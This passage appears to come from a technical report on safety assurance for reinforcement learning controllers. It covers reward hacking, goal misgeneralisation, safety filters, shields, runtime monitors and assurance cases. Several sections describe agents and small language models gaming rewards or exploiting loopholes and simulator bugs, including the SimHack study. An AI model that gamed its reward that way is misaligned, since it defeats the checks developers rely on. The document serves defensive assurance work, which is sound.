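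The researchers wrote the flaws themselves, so five cases out of nine is not an estimate of how often real projects go wrong. The insulin case is also debatable, because a safety regulator might well prefer the larger networks. They counted as misaligned because the true reward was the cost of treatment and they used more insulin, but they also reduced the medical risk.

Accidental flaws can look much the same. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk. At one stage Bora removed the penalty on twisting the waist, because the settings came from a robot with different joints. The humanoid then walked with its waist turned 45 degrees, as far as it would go, at every step. This policy did better than the corrected one on every logged statistic, including reward (27.4 against 25.7) and the share of runs in which the robot fell (2.8 per cent against 5.3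 per cent).

A flaw in a reward can also have no effect until training happens to expose it. In an experiment from *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a simulated robot arm had to reach a target that moved between episodes. The researchers added a bonus of 50 points for holding the tip of the arm in one small region for 15 consecutive steps. Random movements almost never earned the bonus, but the learning algorithm consistently found it once an episode's target fell inside the region. A developer whose targets all lay outside the region could have trained a good controller with this reward, then got a bad one from the same reward after adding targets inside it.

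### The right reward and the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralisation with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward, so the reward matches the task exactly. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

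Training could not have corrected this, because "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The same thing happened in mazes where a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line, but the reward didn't specify whether colour or shape mattered. When the agent then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

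The agent, like the delivery vehicle, had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest estimates to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin used to be. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The two networks had trained together on the same reward but learned different substitutes for the coin. An engineer therefore cannot use the critic's estimates to predict what the actor will do.

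A success rate can also hide the problem by making an agent look as if it has partly learned the intended goal. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50 per cent, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding obstacles. A tester of a physical controller would need a similar comparison with a policy that ignores the intended goal.

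Armstrong and colleagues raised the rate to 71.70 per cent with their company's proprietary method. The agent first explored 50 of the new levels without reward, and the method produced two candidate goals, "coin" and "right". A person picked the correct one, and the agent trained further on it. This worked in a single game, and the method needed access to the new conditions before deployment.

### How much variety is enough?

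The obvious remedy is to vary whatever training kept constant. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could collect them anywhere. The cheese maze required more variation. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within an area around the corner, the agent still relied on location until that area was quite large.

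Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how common training levels that separate the right goal from the wrong one must be in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They used domain randomisation, the standard method of drawing each training level at random from a fixed mix. In two of their three maze tasks, the wrong goal persisted until about 10 per cent of the levels separated the two goals. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough.

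They also explain why a correct reward permits this. Suppose each maze is worth at most 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training mazes. A policy that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. Real training never finds the best policy, and a developer who accepts a result within 0.01 of the best may get this one instead. In general, the wrong goal can survive if the share of training levels that distinguish it from the right goal, α, is no larger than the accepted shortfall from the best average reward, ε. After deployment, the cheese might be away from the corner in every maze.

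Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against the worst case instead. For a policy π in level θ, define the regret as the return it fails to collect:

regret(π, θ) = best possible return in θ − return of π in θ

One program trains the policy while another searches for levels with high regret. If the mouse always runs to the corner, mazes with the cheese elsewhere have high regret, so the second program supplies more of them. A policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is provably also within ε of the best return on any mix of the levels considered. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when only 1 per cent of levels revealed it.

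The practical methods fall short of the theorem. They struggled when revealing levels were extremely rare, and they cannot train on levels that the program can neither draw nor create by editing others. The regret estimate can also be wrong, because the best possible return is usually unknown. For this reason, one regret-based method did worse than plain domain randomisation in a task with keys and chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels. If an engineer had checked the reward only in ordinary conditions, training would concentrate on the unchecked cases.

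The order of training matters too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in mazes to reach objects such as a red cross or a black diamond. Ninety-six of the agents trained on one object for three million steps and then on another for three million more. Brown and Young then tested 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one each agent reached first. Using a single score for each object, they predicted the more common choice in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs.

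Agents trained to reach one object and then another were still attracted to features of the first object after the second stage, even when those features had no part in the second goal. When the two objects shared a colour or shape, swapping the order of the stages could significantly change an agent's final preferences. Two agents could therefore train on the same pair of rewards for the same time and still head for different objects. A manufacturer that buys a trained policy and adapts it with a well-checked reward may still inherit a goal from the supplier's training.

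These results come from games and mazes, where researchers can control the whole environment. *CUPID* (2025) reports a similar result on a real robot that pulled books from a shelf. The robot had to pull the book upright if another book lay on top of it, and sideways otherwise. Its training examples contained both movements equally often, but each movement appeared mostly with one background colour. Against a white background, which usually appeared with the sideways pull, the robot succeeded in only 44 per cent of trials, often because it pulled sideways and the upper book fell. The robot had learned from human demonstrations rather than rewards, so this is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, but it does show that a controller on a real robot can also rely on a misleading cue.

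### Conditions the controller never met

A policy may learn the right goal and still lack the skill to pursue it in new conditions. The walking policy for Bora's humanoid did not control the robot's arms. An early version was trained with the arms fixed, and the robot fell over when an arm was held out sideways because the arm's weight put a sustained load on the hip. No error in the reward explained the fall. To remedy the problem, Bora moved the arms during training and gave the policy their positions and speeds as inputs.

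Conditions can also change by degree. Bora's later training included sudden pushes that changed the robot's speed by up to 0.5 metres per second. Stronger pushes had these effects on 32 simulated robots, averaged over four directions:

| Push (metres per second) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls while walking | 3% | 27% | 35% | 47% |
| Falls while standing | 10% | 38% | 44% | 62% |

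Stronger pushes are harder for any robot, so the training range does not explain all of the increase. The drone study gives a clearer comparison, because the drone's success rate in strong wind rose from 55 to 95 per cent after wind was added to its training. Bora's results come from one simulated robot and one training seed.

A robot's starting position matters in the same way. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes a policy that put cream cheese and butter into a basket in 96 per cent of runs under familiar conditions, but in none after a shift in the starting state. Training on a wider range of starting states let the policy handle larger changes in position and angle, but not tasks that needed a new kind of grasp.

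### Training choices as safety decisions

Several training settings that developers often regard as technical details can determine whether a controller is safe, even when the reward formula stays the same.

A learning algorithm can exploit a fault in the simulator as easily as a fault in the reward. In the game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting. Some policies found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game carried on, so they earned a high reward for doing nothing. Less obvious simulator errors also make results less trustworthy. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) tested robot policies in a simulator that generates video of the likely outcome. Across changes of background, object and clutter, the predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones but were too low.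 Such a simulator can help a developer decide which conditions need more training, but it cannot show that a failure rate is below a required limit.

Suppose the warehouse robot loses 1 point per step and 20 per collision, and that a collision ends the training run. A robot that crashes on its fifth step loses 25 points, while one that completes a safe 35-step delivery loses 35, so the reward favours crashing early. If the run instead continues until delivery, a robot that crashes still has to complete the journey, and the collision only adds to its losses. A reviewer therefore needs both the reward formula and the rule for ending a run to tell which behaviour the reward encourages.

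**The curriculum.** Developers commonly make training harder in stages and promote the policy when it passes some test. Bora wanted the humanoid to lift one leg and promoted it when its average joint error was below 0.25 radians. The hip missed its target by 1.03 radians, or 59 degrees, and the robot kept both feet on the ground. But that error lasted for only about 30 per cent of the movement and affected one of ten joints, so it added only

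0.3 × 1.03 / 10 ≈ 0.03 radians

to the average. The policy passed all seven promotions as early as the rules allowed without having learned to lift its leg. A sensible alternative, which Bora adopted, is to test the largest error and check that the foot has actually left the ground.

Bora's checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) included the weights but not the stage of the curriculum. When training resumed from one of them, the target speed dropped from 1.7 to 1.0 metres per second and stayed there for 2,000 rounds of training, and the terrain became easier. The reward formula had not changed, but the robot was no longer practising the harder part of its task.

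Choosing between checkpoints is also risky. Learning algorithms randomly vary a policy's actions during training to explore alternatives. This variation tipped the humanoid's foot enough for the log to record 61 to 69 per cent of the intended lift. Without it, the policy did not lift the foot at all. In another test, Bora pushed all the simulated robots at the same point in their stride. From one side, a push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88 per cent of them, while a push of 2.0 metres per second knocked over only 50 per cent. Testing more robots in the same way would have made these figures more precise, but they would still have been misleading. Pushing each robot at a different time removed the anomaly.

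More training does not always make a controller safer. In Riverraid, with a reward that put too little weight on smooth flight, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued, while the proxy reward kept improving. A developer who saved the version with the highest training reward would have chosen one trained for too long. Stopping earlier would have given a better policy, but the developer needs a separate measure of the requirement to know when to stop.

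The random seed sets the random numbers for a training run, including the network's starting weights. Its effect varies between problems. Langosco and colleagues found that training produced the wrong goal consistently across several seeds, so repeating the training with different seeds would not have exposed it. Other failures appear much sooner in some runs than in others. The best measurements of this variation come from language models.

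### What language models add

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study by Google researchers, examined small language models that learned to solve programming problems by reinforcement learning. The models could earn the reward by exploiting a deliberate loophole instead of solving the problem. The researchers did 325 training runs across 33 combinations of model, problem order and settings. They recorded the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts used the loophole.

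Hacking took over at widely different points in training, even when the starting model was the same. The learning rate and the number of attempts per problem both affected the timing, and more attempts made it happen earlier. Putting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse. With a better order for the same problems, the model trained for almost twice as long before hacking took over. The timing also varied by chance between runs with identical settings. Estimates of the typical onset based on five runs were off by 24 per cent on average when compared with five further runs. How often a model hacked before training poorly predicted when hacking would take over.

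Deng and colleagues cite studies including Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training as evidence that reinforcement learning can discover a rare hack and quickly make it common. They also cite work suggesting that models that hack their rewards during training may take harmful actions once deployed.

Goal misgeneralisation also has a counterpart here. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), language models learned to answer factual questions with a web search and mathematical ones with a Python program. The factual questions always came with particular formatting. When the researchers added that formatting to a mathematical question, the model searched the web. The formatting played the same role as the right-hand end of the level in CoinRun.

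The mechanism should carry over to physical controllers. A reinforcement learning algorithm strengthens the behaviors it has tried that earned a reward, so the order and range of its experience affect which flaws in the reward it finds. The robot arm with the planted bonus is a direct example from control. The onset times and percentages do not carry over, because they depend on those models and programming problems.

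There is even less reason to expect one kind of cheating to spread into general misconduct in the delivery vehicle. A language model is first trained on a vast amount of human writing, including plenty about cheating and sabotage, and it can edit files or write messages. The vehicle's network turns 48 range readings into two wheel speeds. It can still drive badly, but it hasn't been trained on human writing and has few other ways to do harm. The difference is smaller for the robots that now use policies built on large pretrained models.

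### Why a reviewer needs the training conditions

Two CoinRun agents with the same reward can behave differently. One agent trained with every coin on the right, and the other with 2 per cent of the coins in random places. The first runs past a coin that the second would collect. Even a detailed review of the reward formula would not reveal this difference, because the formula does not contain the positions of the coins. A safety assessment therefore also needs evidence about training.

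Good training conditions cannot make up for a bad reward either. If the motorway policy is rewarded for high average speed rather than short journeys, training it on more varied traffic may only teach it to block more slip roads.

All these failures show up in behaviour, so black-box testing can expose them by moving the coin, holding out the robot's arm or changing the background. Ellis and colleagues recommend explicit tests for both reward hacking and wrongly learned concepts. But it is hard to choose the tests. A warehouse robot meets thousands of things it could have wrongly learned to rely on, including floor markings, the time of day and the sound of a conveyor belt, and a tester cannot vary every combination of them.

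Knowing the training conditions helps a tester choose what to vary. If the packing station stood in 500 different places during training but always under the same lamp, the tester knows to move the lamp. If the humanoid's arms never moved, the tester can begin by moving an arm. Without that information, a tester may run thousands of trials with the station still under the lamp, and the robot will pass them all.

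## Can safety be enforced without relying on the reward?

A warehouse robot that drives to the wrong place does little harm if a separate mechanism stops it from hitting people on the way. Some engineers therefore want the safety argument to rest on limits outside the reward. The reward would govern only how well the controller does its job. If the limits hold for every possible policy, a mistake in the reward can make the robot slow or useless but not dangerous, and a regulator does not need to examine the reward formula.

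*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest theoretical support for enforcing safety without relying on the reward. It studies safety filters, which check each action a policy proposes and replace the unsafe ones. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged. Oh and colleagues proved that a policy behind a perfect filter never fails, even during training, if it starts in a safe state. They also proved that, with a suitable learning algorithm and enough training, the filtered policy performs as well as the best policy that never fails. Engineers could then build one filter and reuse it for many tasks in the same environment.

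### A limit on the average

A more modest approach keeps the learning algorithm in charge of safety but gives it the limit directly. A constrained Markov decision process counts costs separately from rewards, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises J(π), the expected return, subject to

J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_C(π) is the expected total cost and d is the limit. For the warehouse robot, d is 0.005, the required limit of one collision in 200 deliveries, and nobody has to choose a collision penalty.

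Many algorithms solve this problem by combining the return and the limit in a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ works as a collision penalty that the algorithm adjusts after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

The constant η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the robot's collision rate is above the limit and falls while it is within the limit, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price.

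This solves the problem of the new shelves, which raised the break-even penalty from about 789 to about 2,105, above the engineer's fixed penalty of 1,000. During retraining, λ rises to the new break-even value.

In the original layout, though, the best policy under the limit does not always take route B. Route A carries a 2 per cent risk of collision and route B 0.1 per cent, so a robot that chooses route A with probability q complies as long as

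0.02q + 0.001(1 − q) ≤ 0.005

This allows q to be as high as 0.004/0.019, or about 21 per cent. Route A is 15 steps shorter, so at this maximum the robot's average trip falls from 35 steps to about 31.8. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) notes that the best policy in a constrained problem may have to be random in this way.

The policy averages one collision in 200 deliveries, which meets the required limit, but it sends about one delivery in five through an aisle where the risk is four times that limit. To protect the people in that aisle, engineers have to apply the limit to each delivery separately.

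No fixed penalty produces the 21 per cent mixture. Route A is best when the penalty is below 789, route B is best when it is above 789, and at 789 every mixture is equally good. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 10,000, and the robot learns the best route for the current λ in every round. Each round on route A raises λ by 150, and each round on route B lowers it by 40. The robot takes route A for six rounds, until λ reaches 900. It then takes route B for three rounds, route A for one, and keeps alternating. In the long run it uses route A in 4 rounds out of 19, which is the right proportion, but a developer who stops training after any one round gets a robot that always takes the same route, possibly the wrong one.

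Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that this problem also arises outside contrived cases. One of their agents must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. No fixed weighting of rewards reliably teaches it to do so. They solve this by continuing to update the multipliers while the controller is in service. The warehouse robot would then start using the busy aisle whenever its recent collision record was good enough, which a safety assessor might find hard to accept.

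The first six rounds on route A also break the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the usual update to λ responds only to the accumulated excess, so it reacts late and then overshoots. They reduced the swings by making λ also respond to the current excess and its rate of change. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the instability as a widely recognised problem. This instability matters most when a robot trains among real people.

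Averages can also hide bad runs. If a delivery vehicle is limited to an average of 20 steps per mission in unsafe zones, it can spend no steps there in nine missions and 200 in the tenth and still meet the limit. In a simulated driving task in *Saute RL* (2022), a widely used constrained method had an average safety cost of 16.75 per run, but at least one run in ten had a safety cost of 53 or more. The paper's own method averaged 0.22, and at least 99 per cent of its runs had a safety cost of zero. The remaining runs must therefore have averaged at least 22.

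Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability of a bad run instead. If the total cost C has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the limit ℓ is above the mean, Cantelli's inequality gives

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

A vehicle that averages 8 unsafe steps with a standard deviation of 4 will reach 20 unsafe steps in at most 10 per cent of missions, whatever the shape of the distribution. Tangri and Calliess's method was the only one they tested that reliably kept to its limit on all three benchmark tasks. The bound is cautious, so it also rejects some policies that would have met the limit. The mean and standard deviation come from training runs, so they are a poor guide to conditions that training left out.

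### Building a shield

A shield blocks forbidden actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank. The learned controller opens and closes the inlet valve to try to save energy, but it is not given the relationship between the water level and the heater's consumption. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

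Engineers can build the shield before any training:

1. Translate the safety rule from temporal logic into an automaton, which remembers how recently the valve moved.
2. Write a coarse model of the environment. For the tank, it says that 1 to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. It needs no probabilities.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the environment chooses any flow the model allows and the controller chooses the valve setting. The tank's game has 602 states.
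4. Remove the states that break the rule, and then every state from which the environment can force a violation.
5. Allow an action only if it leads to one of the remaining states, whatever the environment does.

An engineer can check the result by hand. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if nothing flows out, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Closing it can lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield keeps it open while the level is below 4 litres.

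The shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the policy's choice when that choice is unsafe. Replacement works even with a policy that another supplier has already trained. But a policy that trains behind this kind of shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them. The shield then has to stay in place for as long as the controller is in use.

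The guarantee holds only if the tank behaves as the model assumes. If a worn valve lets in 3 litres per second, opening it when the tank holds 93 litres can cause an overflow. The shield does not prevent this, because its construction counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller.

The warehouse is harder to shield than the tank. If the model allows a person to step out from behind any shelf, both routes can end in a collision, and a shield that forbids every possible collision will keep the robot parked. The engineers would need a rule that the robot can always follow, such as driving slowly enough to stop within the clear space ahead.

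### A monitor and a backup

The Simplex architecture can enforce a rule like this without searching a whole game in advance. It combines an unverified main controller, such as a learned policy, with a backup controller and a monitor that switches between them. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the backup only has to be simple, verified and able to maintain or recover safety. For the warehouse robot, it could be a short program that applies the brakes.

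The monitor must act before the danger becomes unavoidable. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no controller can save it. They reserve the term "safe set" for states from which the machine can keep obeying the rule. For a robot at speed v with braking deceleration b and clear distance D, that means

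v² / 2b ≤ D

At 2 metres per second and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 2 metres.

One kind of monitor simulates the policy's command for one step and then simulates the backup controller from there. If the simulated robot stops without hitting anything, the real robot carries out the command. Otherwise the backup takes over. Either way, the robot still has a safe way to stop at the next step, so repeating the check at every step can protect it indefinitely.

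In the traditional design, the backup stays in control after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) allows control to return to the learned policy and retrains the policy to make it safer. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to verify the backup in advance. Instead, a monitor checks each plan the backup proposes. If a new plan fails the check, the machine can follow the last one that passed.

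F-16 fighters have carried a system of this kind since 2014, with a human pilot as the main controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicted an impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It did this without a model of the pilot's decisions, which makes the design attractive for neural networks.

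### Restricting what the policy can choose

Engineers can avoid run-time corrections if every choice open to the policy is already safe. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (September 2026) applies this idea to a four-rotor drone that flies a short path and then hovers. The designers prepared 81 feedback controllers, each a fixed rule that turns tracking errors into commands. The learned network only chooses which controller to use, every tenth of a second.

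Certifying each controller separately would not be enough, because switching between two stable controllers can make errors grow. The designers needed one measure of error that all 81 controllers reduce. Let z be a list of 14 errors in quantities such as position and velocity. The Lyapunov function

V(z) = zᵀPz

combines them into a single number, a little like energy, with weights in the matrix P. If the errors change at the rate A_i z under controller i, the designers require

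A_iᵀP + PA_i ⪯ −Q

for all 81 controllers, with the same P and Q. Both matrices are positive definite, which means that V is positive and falls whenever there is any error. Changes in the planned path push the errors up again, but the designers can choose a level ρ at which the controllers outweigh that push. A drone that starts with V at or below ρ then stays there, even if the network picks controllers at random. They also choose ρ small enough to keep every error within its limit. The reward contains no safety penalty.

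The researchers started 700 simulated flights with V between 5 and 90 per cent of ρ, using fixed, learned and random choices of controller. V never exceeded ρ. Over 40 ordinary test scenarios, the learned policy hovered with a typical position error of about 11 millimetres, 18 per cent less than that of one standard controller from the same library. The standard controller was also safe in every flight, so learning improved performance without changing safety, as the designers intended.

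The certificate assumes that the drone matches its model exactly, that its commands never reach the actuators' limits, and that its sensors have no delay. It also covers only tracking errors, so a drone could follow a badly planned path into a tree without violating it.

The researchers tested some of these assumptions. With a sensing delay of 60 milliseconds, the learned policy stayed safe in all 200 flights, while a similar policy whose 81 controllers had no shared certificate stayed safe in only 2 per cent. The certificate may not explain the whole difference, because the 81 controllers also included more aggressive ones, which generally tolerate delay poorly. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, no policy was safe.

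### Assuring the safeguard

These methods move much of the burden of proof from the policy to the safeguard. Oh and colleagues' theorem assumes a perfect filter, but computing one exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables. They tested a simulated car with more than 40 observations, so they used reinforcement learning to approximate the filter. One version, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, reduced violations but did not eliminate them. Another, which simulated the car's path ahead, had no violations across two tasks and five random seeds. However, that version could rely on a stopped car being safe in these tasks, and it did not have to predict how a real car would move on a road.

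Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee fails when the machine differs significantly from its model. If a wet floor halves the robot's deceleration, it needs 4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, but the monitor still allows only 2 metres. Engineers can add a margin for such errors, but the backup will then take over more often.

A safeguard can also cause accidents. The F-16 system has requirements that do not follow from the rule "do not hit the ground". It must put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. For example, it must not activate during refuelling or landing. In 1995, researchers studied how late it should act by having pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they felt they had to. The study led to a rule that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remain. One pilot warned that a single false alarm would probably lead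 pilots to switch it off.

Hobbs and colleagues give the system's reliability as 98 per cent. A safeguard that fails in 2 per cent of emergencies can save many lives, but it cannot by itself meet a target of one catastrophe in a billion hours. To meet that target, the policy would have to cause an emergency no more than once in 20 million hours, which no feasible test programme could show. Hobbs and colleagues therefore regard run-time assurance as an addition to confidence in the main controller, not a substitute for it.

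Multiplying the two failure rates also assumes that the failures are independent. A learning algorithm can find gaps in a filter just as it finds bugs in a simulator. If engineers leave collisions out of the reward because the filter is supposed to prevent them, the reward does not discourage the policy from taking a dangerous shortcut that the filter mistakenly allows.

Frequent intervention can also wear out actuators. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a policy that ignores safety can keep pushing against the boundary, so that the filter repeatedly jerks it back. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found that including the filter in training reduced such chattering and improved final performance. But training cannot recover all the performance lost to a safeguard that is too strict. *Safe Reinforcement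 Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) concludes that performance under its method depends on how often the safeguard would override even the best policy.

### What is left for early assurance

For a hazard that a sound safeguard covers, developers do not have to justify the size of a penalty, show that the policy learned the intended goal, or prove that training included every relevant condition. They can also retrain the policy without repeating the safety proof. This greatly reduces the work and weakens the claim that assurance always needs evidence about the reward and training. If the safeguard is itself a trained network, developers still need some of that evidence for the safeguard.

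Training a robot behind a filter makes early requirements more important, because the filter must be in place before the first training step. By then, engineers must have analysed the hazards, written the safety rule and modelled the environment. They also need a backup and a state in which the machine can safely remain. A warehouse robot can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying and may be able to circle in clear airspace.

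Some hazards have no safe state to fall back on. If a robot carries urgent medicine, parking it prevents a collision but may harm the patient. A filter can forbid dangerous movements, but it cannot make the robot arrive on time. Arriving on time depends on how well the policy performs, so the reward is still part of the safety argument for this hazard.

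## How is an assurance case built for a reinforcement learning component?

An assurance case explains which claim each piece of evidence supports and why the claims together are enough to show that a system is safe. Without that explanation, an engineer may have a thousand simulated missions, a proof about part of a network and a filter that stops the robot in time, and still not have shown that the robot is safe. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the explicit safety argument to the 1970s and the notations for drawing it to the 1990s. A safety case for air traffic control can have more than 500 pages and refer to about 400 other documents, according to *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024).

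### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a widely used way to diagram the argument, with a different shape for each kind of statement. The table applies GSN to one requirement for Imrie and colleagues' simulated delivery vehicle. The example wording is invented.

| Element | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The vehicle hits the obstacle in at most one mission in ten. |
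| Context | Rounded rectangle | Each mission has one obstacle and eight unsafe zones in random positions. |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately for ordinary missions and for missions that start near the obstacle. |
| Justification | Ellipse marked J | A collision is most likely when the vehicle starts near the obstacle. |
| Assumption | Ellipse marked A | The simulator reproduces the vehicle and its surroundings accurately. |
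| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Report on 500 ordinary test missions. |

A strategy describes how a goal breaks down into smaller goals, and the breakdown continues until evidence supports each of the lowest goals. One style of arrow links a goal to whatever supports it, and another links it to its context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows cannot form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. A diamond marks a goal that still lacks support, so readers can find the gaps.

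Engineers often reuse the structure of an earlier argument. A GSN pattern is a diagram of such a structure with blanks for each project to fill in, as in "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements". Patterns save work and spread good practice, but an argument that was sound for one machine can be dangerously wrong for another.

Bragg and Habli drew an early GSN argument for reinforcement learning in 2018. Four smaller goals support its top goal, that the system is acceptably safe: the system is in a safe configuration, it can change its configuration safely, it can move safely into a fail-safe state, and it is safe once there. Bragg and Habli considered a system that keeps learning in service, so every reward or cost it receives could change how it behaves. They concluded that the choice of rewards and costs has a critical effect on safety. But they gave no evidence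 for any of the four goals, and none of the goals is that the reward itself is adequate. For a controller that stops learning before it goes into service, like the delivery vehicle, safe reconfiguration depends mainly on what developers do when they retrain it.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method from the University of York for building an assurance case while developers build the component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method for networks that learn from labelled examples, and illustrates it with a program that finds stop signs in video from a car. The safety requirements include correct detection in 95 per cent of frames when a sign is within 80 metres. The engineers translate these requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on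 a standard measure of detection accuracy, which the program must also reach in rain, fog and glare. They then derive requirements for the training photographs. They remove photographs from Germany that show signs not found on British roads, and add synthetic images because too few photographs show heavy rain.

With reinforcement learning, the vehicle generates its training data as it drives, so there is no fixed set of photographs to inspect. AMLAS-RL, the adaptation of AMLAS that Imrie and colleagues published in July 2025, therefore replaces the datasets with plans.

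| Stage | AMLAS | Changes in AMLAS-RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Describe the system and its setting, and decide which safety requirements apply to the component. | None |
| 2. Requirements | Translate them into measures of performance and robustness. | A controller in full command may need no translation. Engineers note which requirements conflict with its main task. |
| 3. Data | Collect data for development, internal tests and verification. | Write a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. |
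| 4. Learning | Train candidate networks and choose one using the internal tests. | Design the reward and record it. |
| 5. Verification | An independent team tests the chosen network. | Include scenarios that could expose reward hacking. |
| 6. Deployment | Install the network, test the whole system and monitor it. | Record sequences of behaviour around each failure. |

At the end of each stage, the team fills in a GSN pattern. The completed patterns together form the component's safety case. If the team finds a problem at any stage, it returns to an earlier stage.

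AMLAS requires data to be accurate, complete, relevant and balanced. Imrie and colleagues apply the same four tests to a simulator and its training plan:

- Accuracy: the simulator must reproduce the physics of the real machine.
- Completeness: it must cover the conditions in which the machine will work.
- Relevance: its simulated sensor readings must resemble those of the real sensors.
- Balance: the training plan must encourage exploration and, where appropriate, return the learner to situations it has already met.

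The training plan also specifies how each practice run begins and ends and how developers will track progress. The internal test plan describes how developers will evaluate their own candidates. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it.

This separation guards against overestimating a candidate's performance because it was chosen for its high score. Suppose ten vehicles all have a true success rate of 58 per cent, and each attempts 1,000 missions. By luck alone, the highest scorer will typically succeed in about 60.4 per cent of them. If the developer picks that vehicle and reports its score, it will seem to meet a 60 per cent requirement, but in a fresh set of missions its score will probably fall back towards 58 per cent.

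### Where the reward comes in

AMLAS-RL puts requirements before training, in line with the first of the three claims about early assurance. In stage 2, engineers consider which requirements would be hard to include in a reward. For the delivery vehicle, they flag the limits on collisions and time in unsafe zones, because both can conflict with reaching the goal. They write the reward formula only in stage 4, and different candidates may have different rewards.

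Imrie and colleagues acknowledge that stages 3 and 4 overlap. The reward affects where the vehicle goes during training, and therefore whether its experience is complete and balanced. A reviewer needs the reward formula from stage 4 to finish judging the training plan from stage 3.

The reward also plays a fairly small part in the argument. In the AMLAS pattern for stage 4, developers claim that they chose a suitable model type, parameters and process. All three claims rest on the model development log, which the developers write themselves. AMLAS-RL adds the reward to this log but adds no separate claim that the reward is adequate, so the log can contain the whole formula without giving a reviewer any reason to think it is a good one. A developer could add such a claim, for example "Candidates that score well on this reward also tend to meet the three requirements." The evidence might be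 a comparison of several candidates' rewards with their collision rates and time in unsafe zones.

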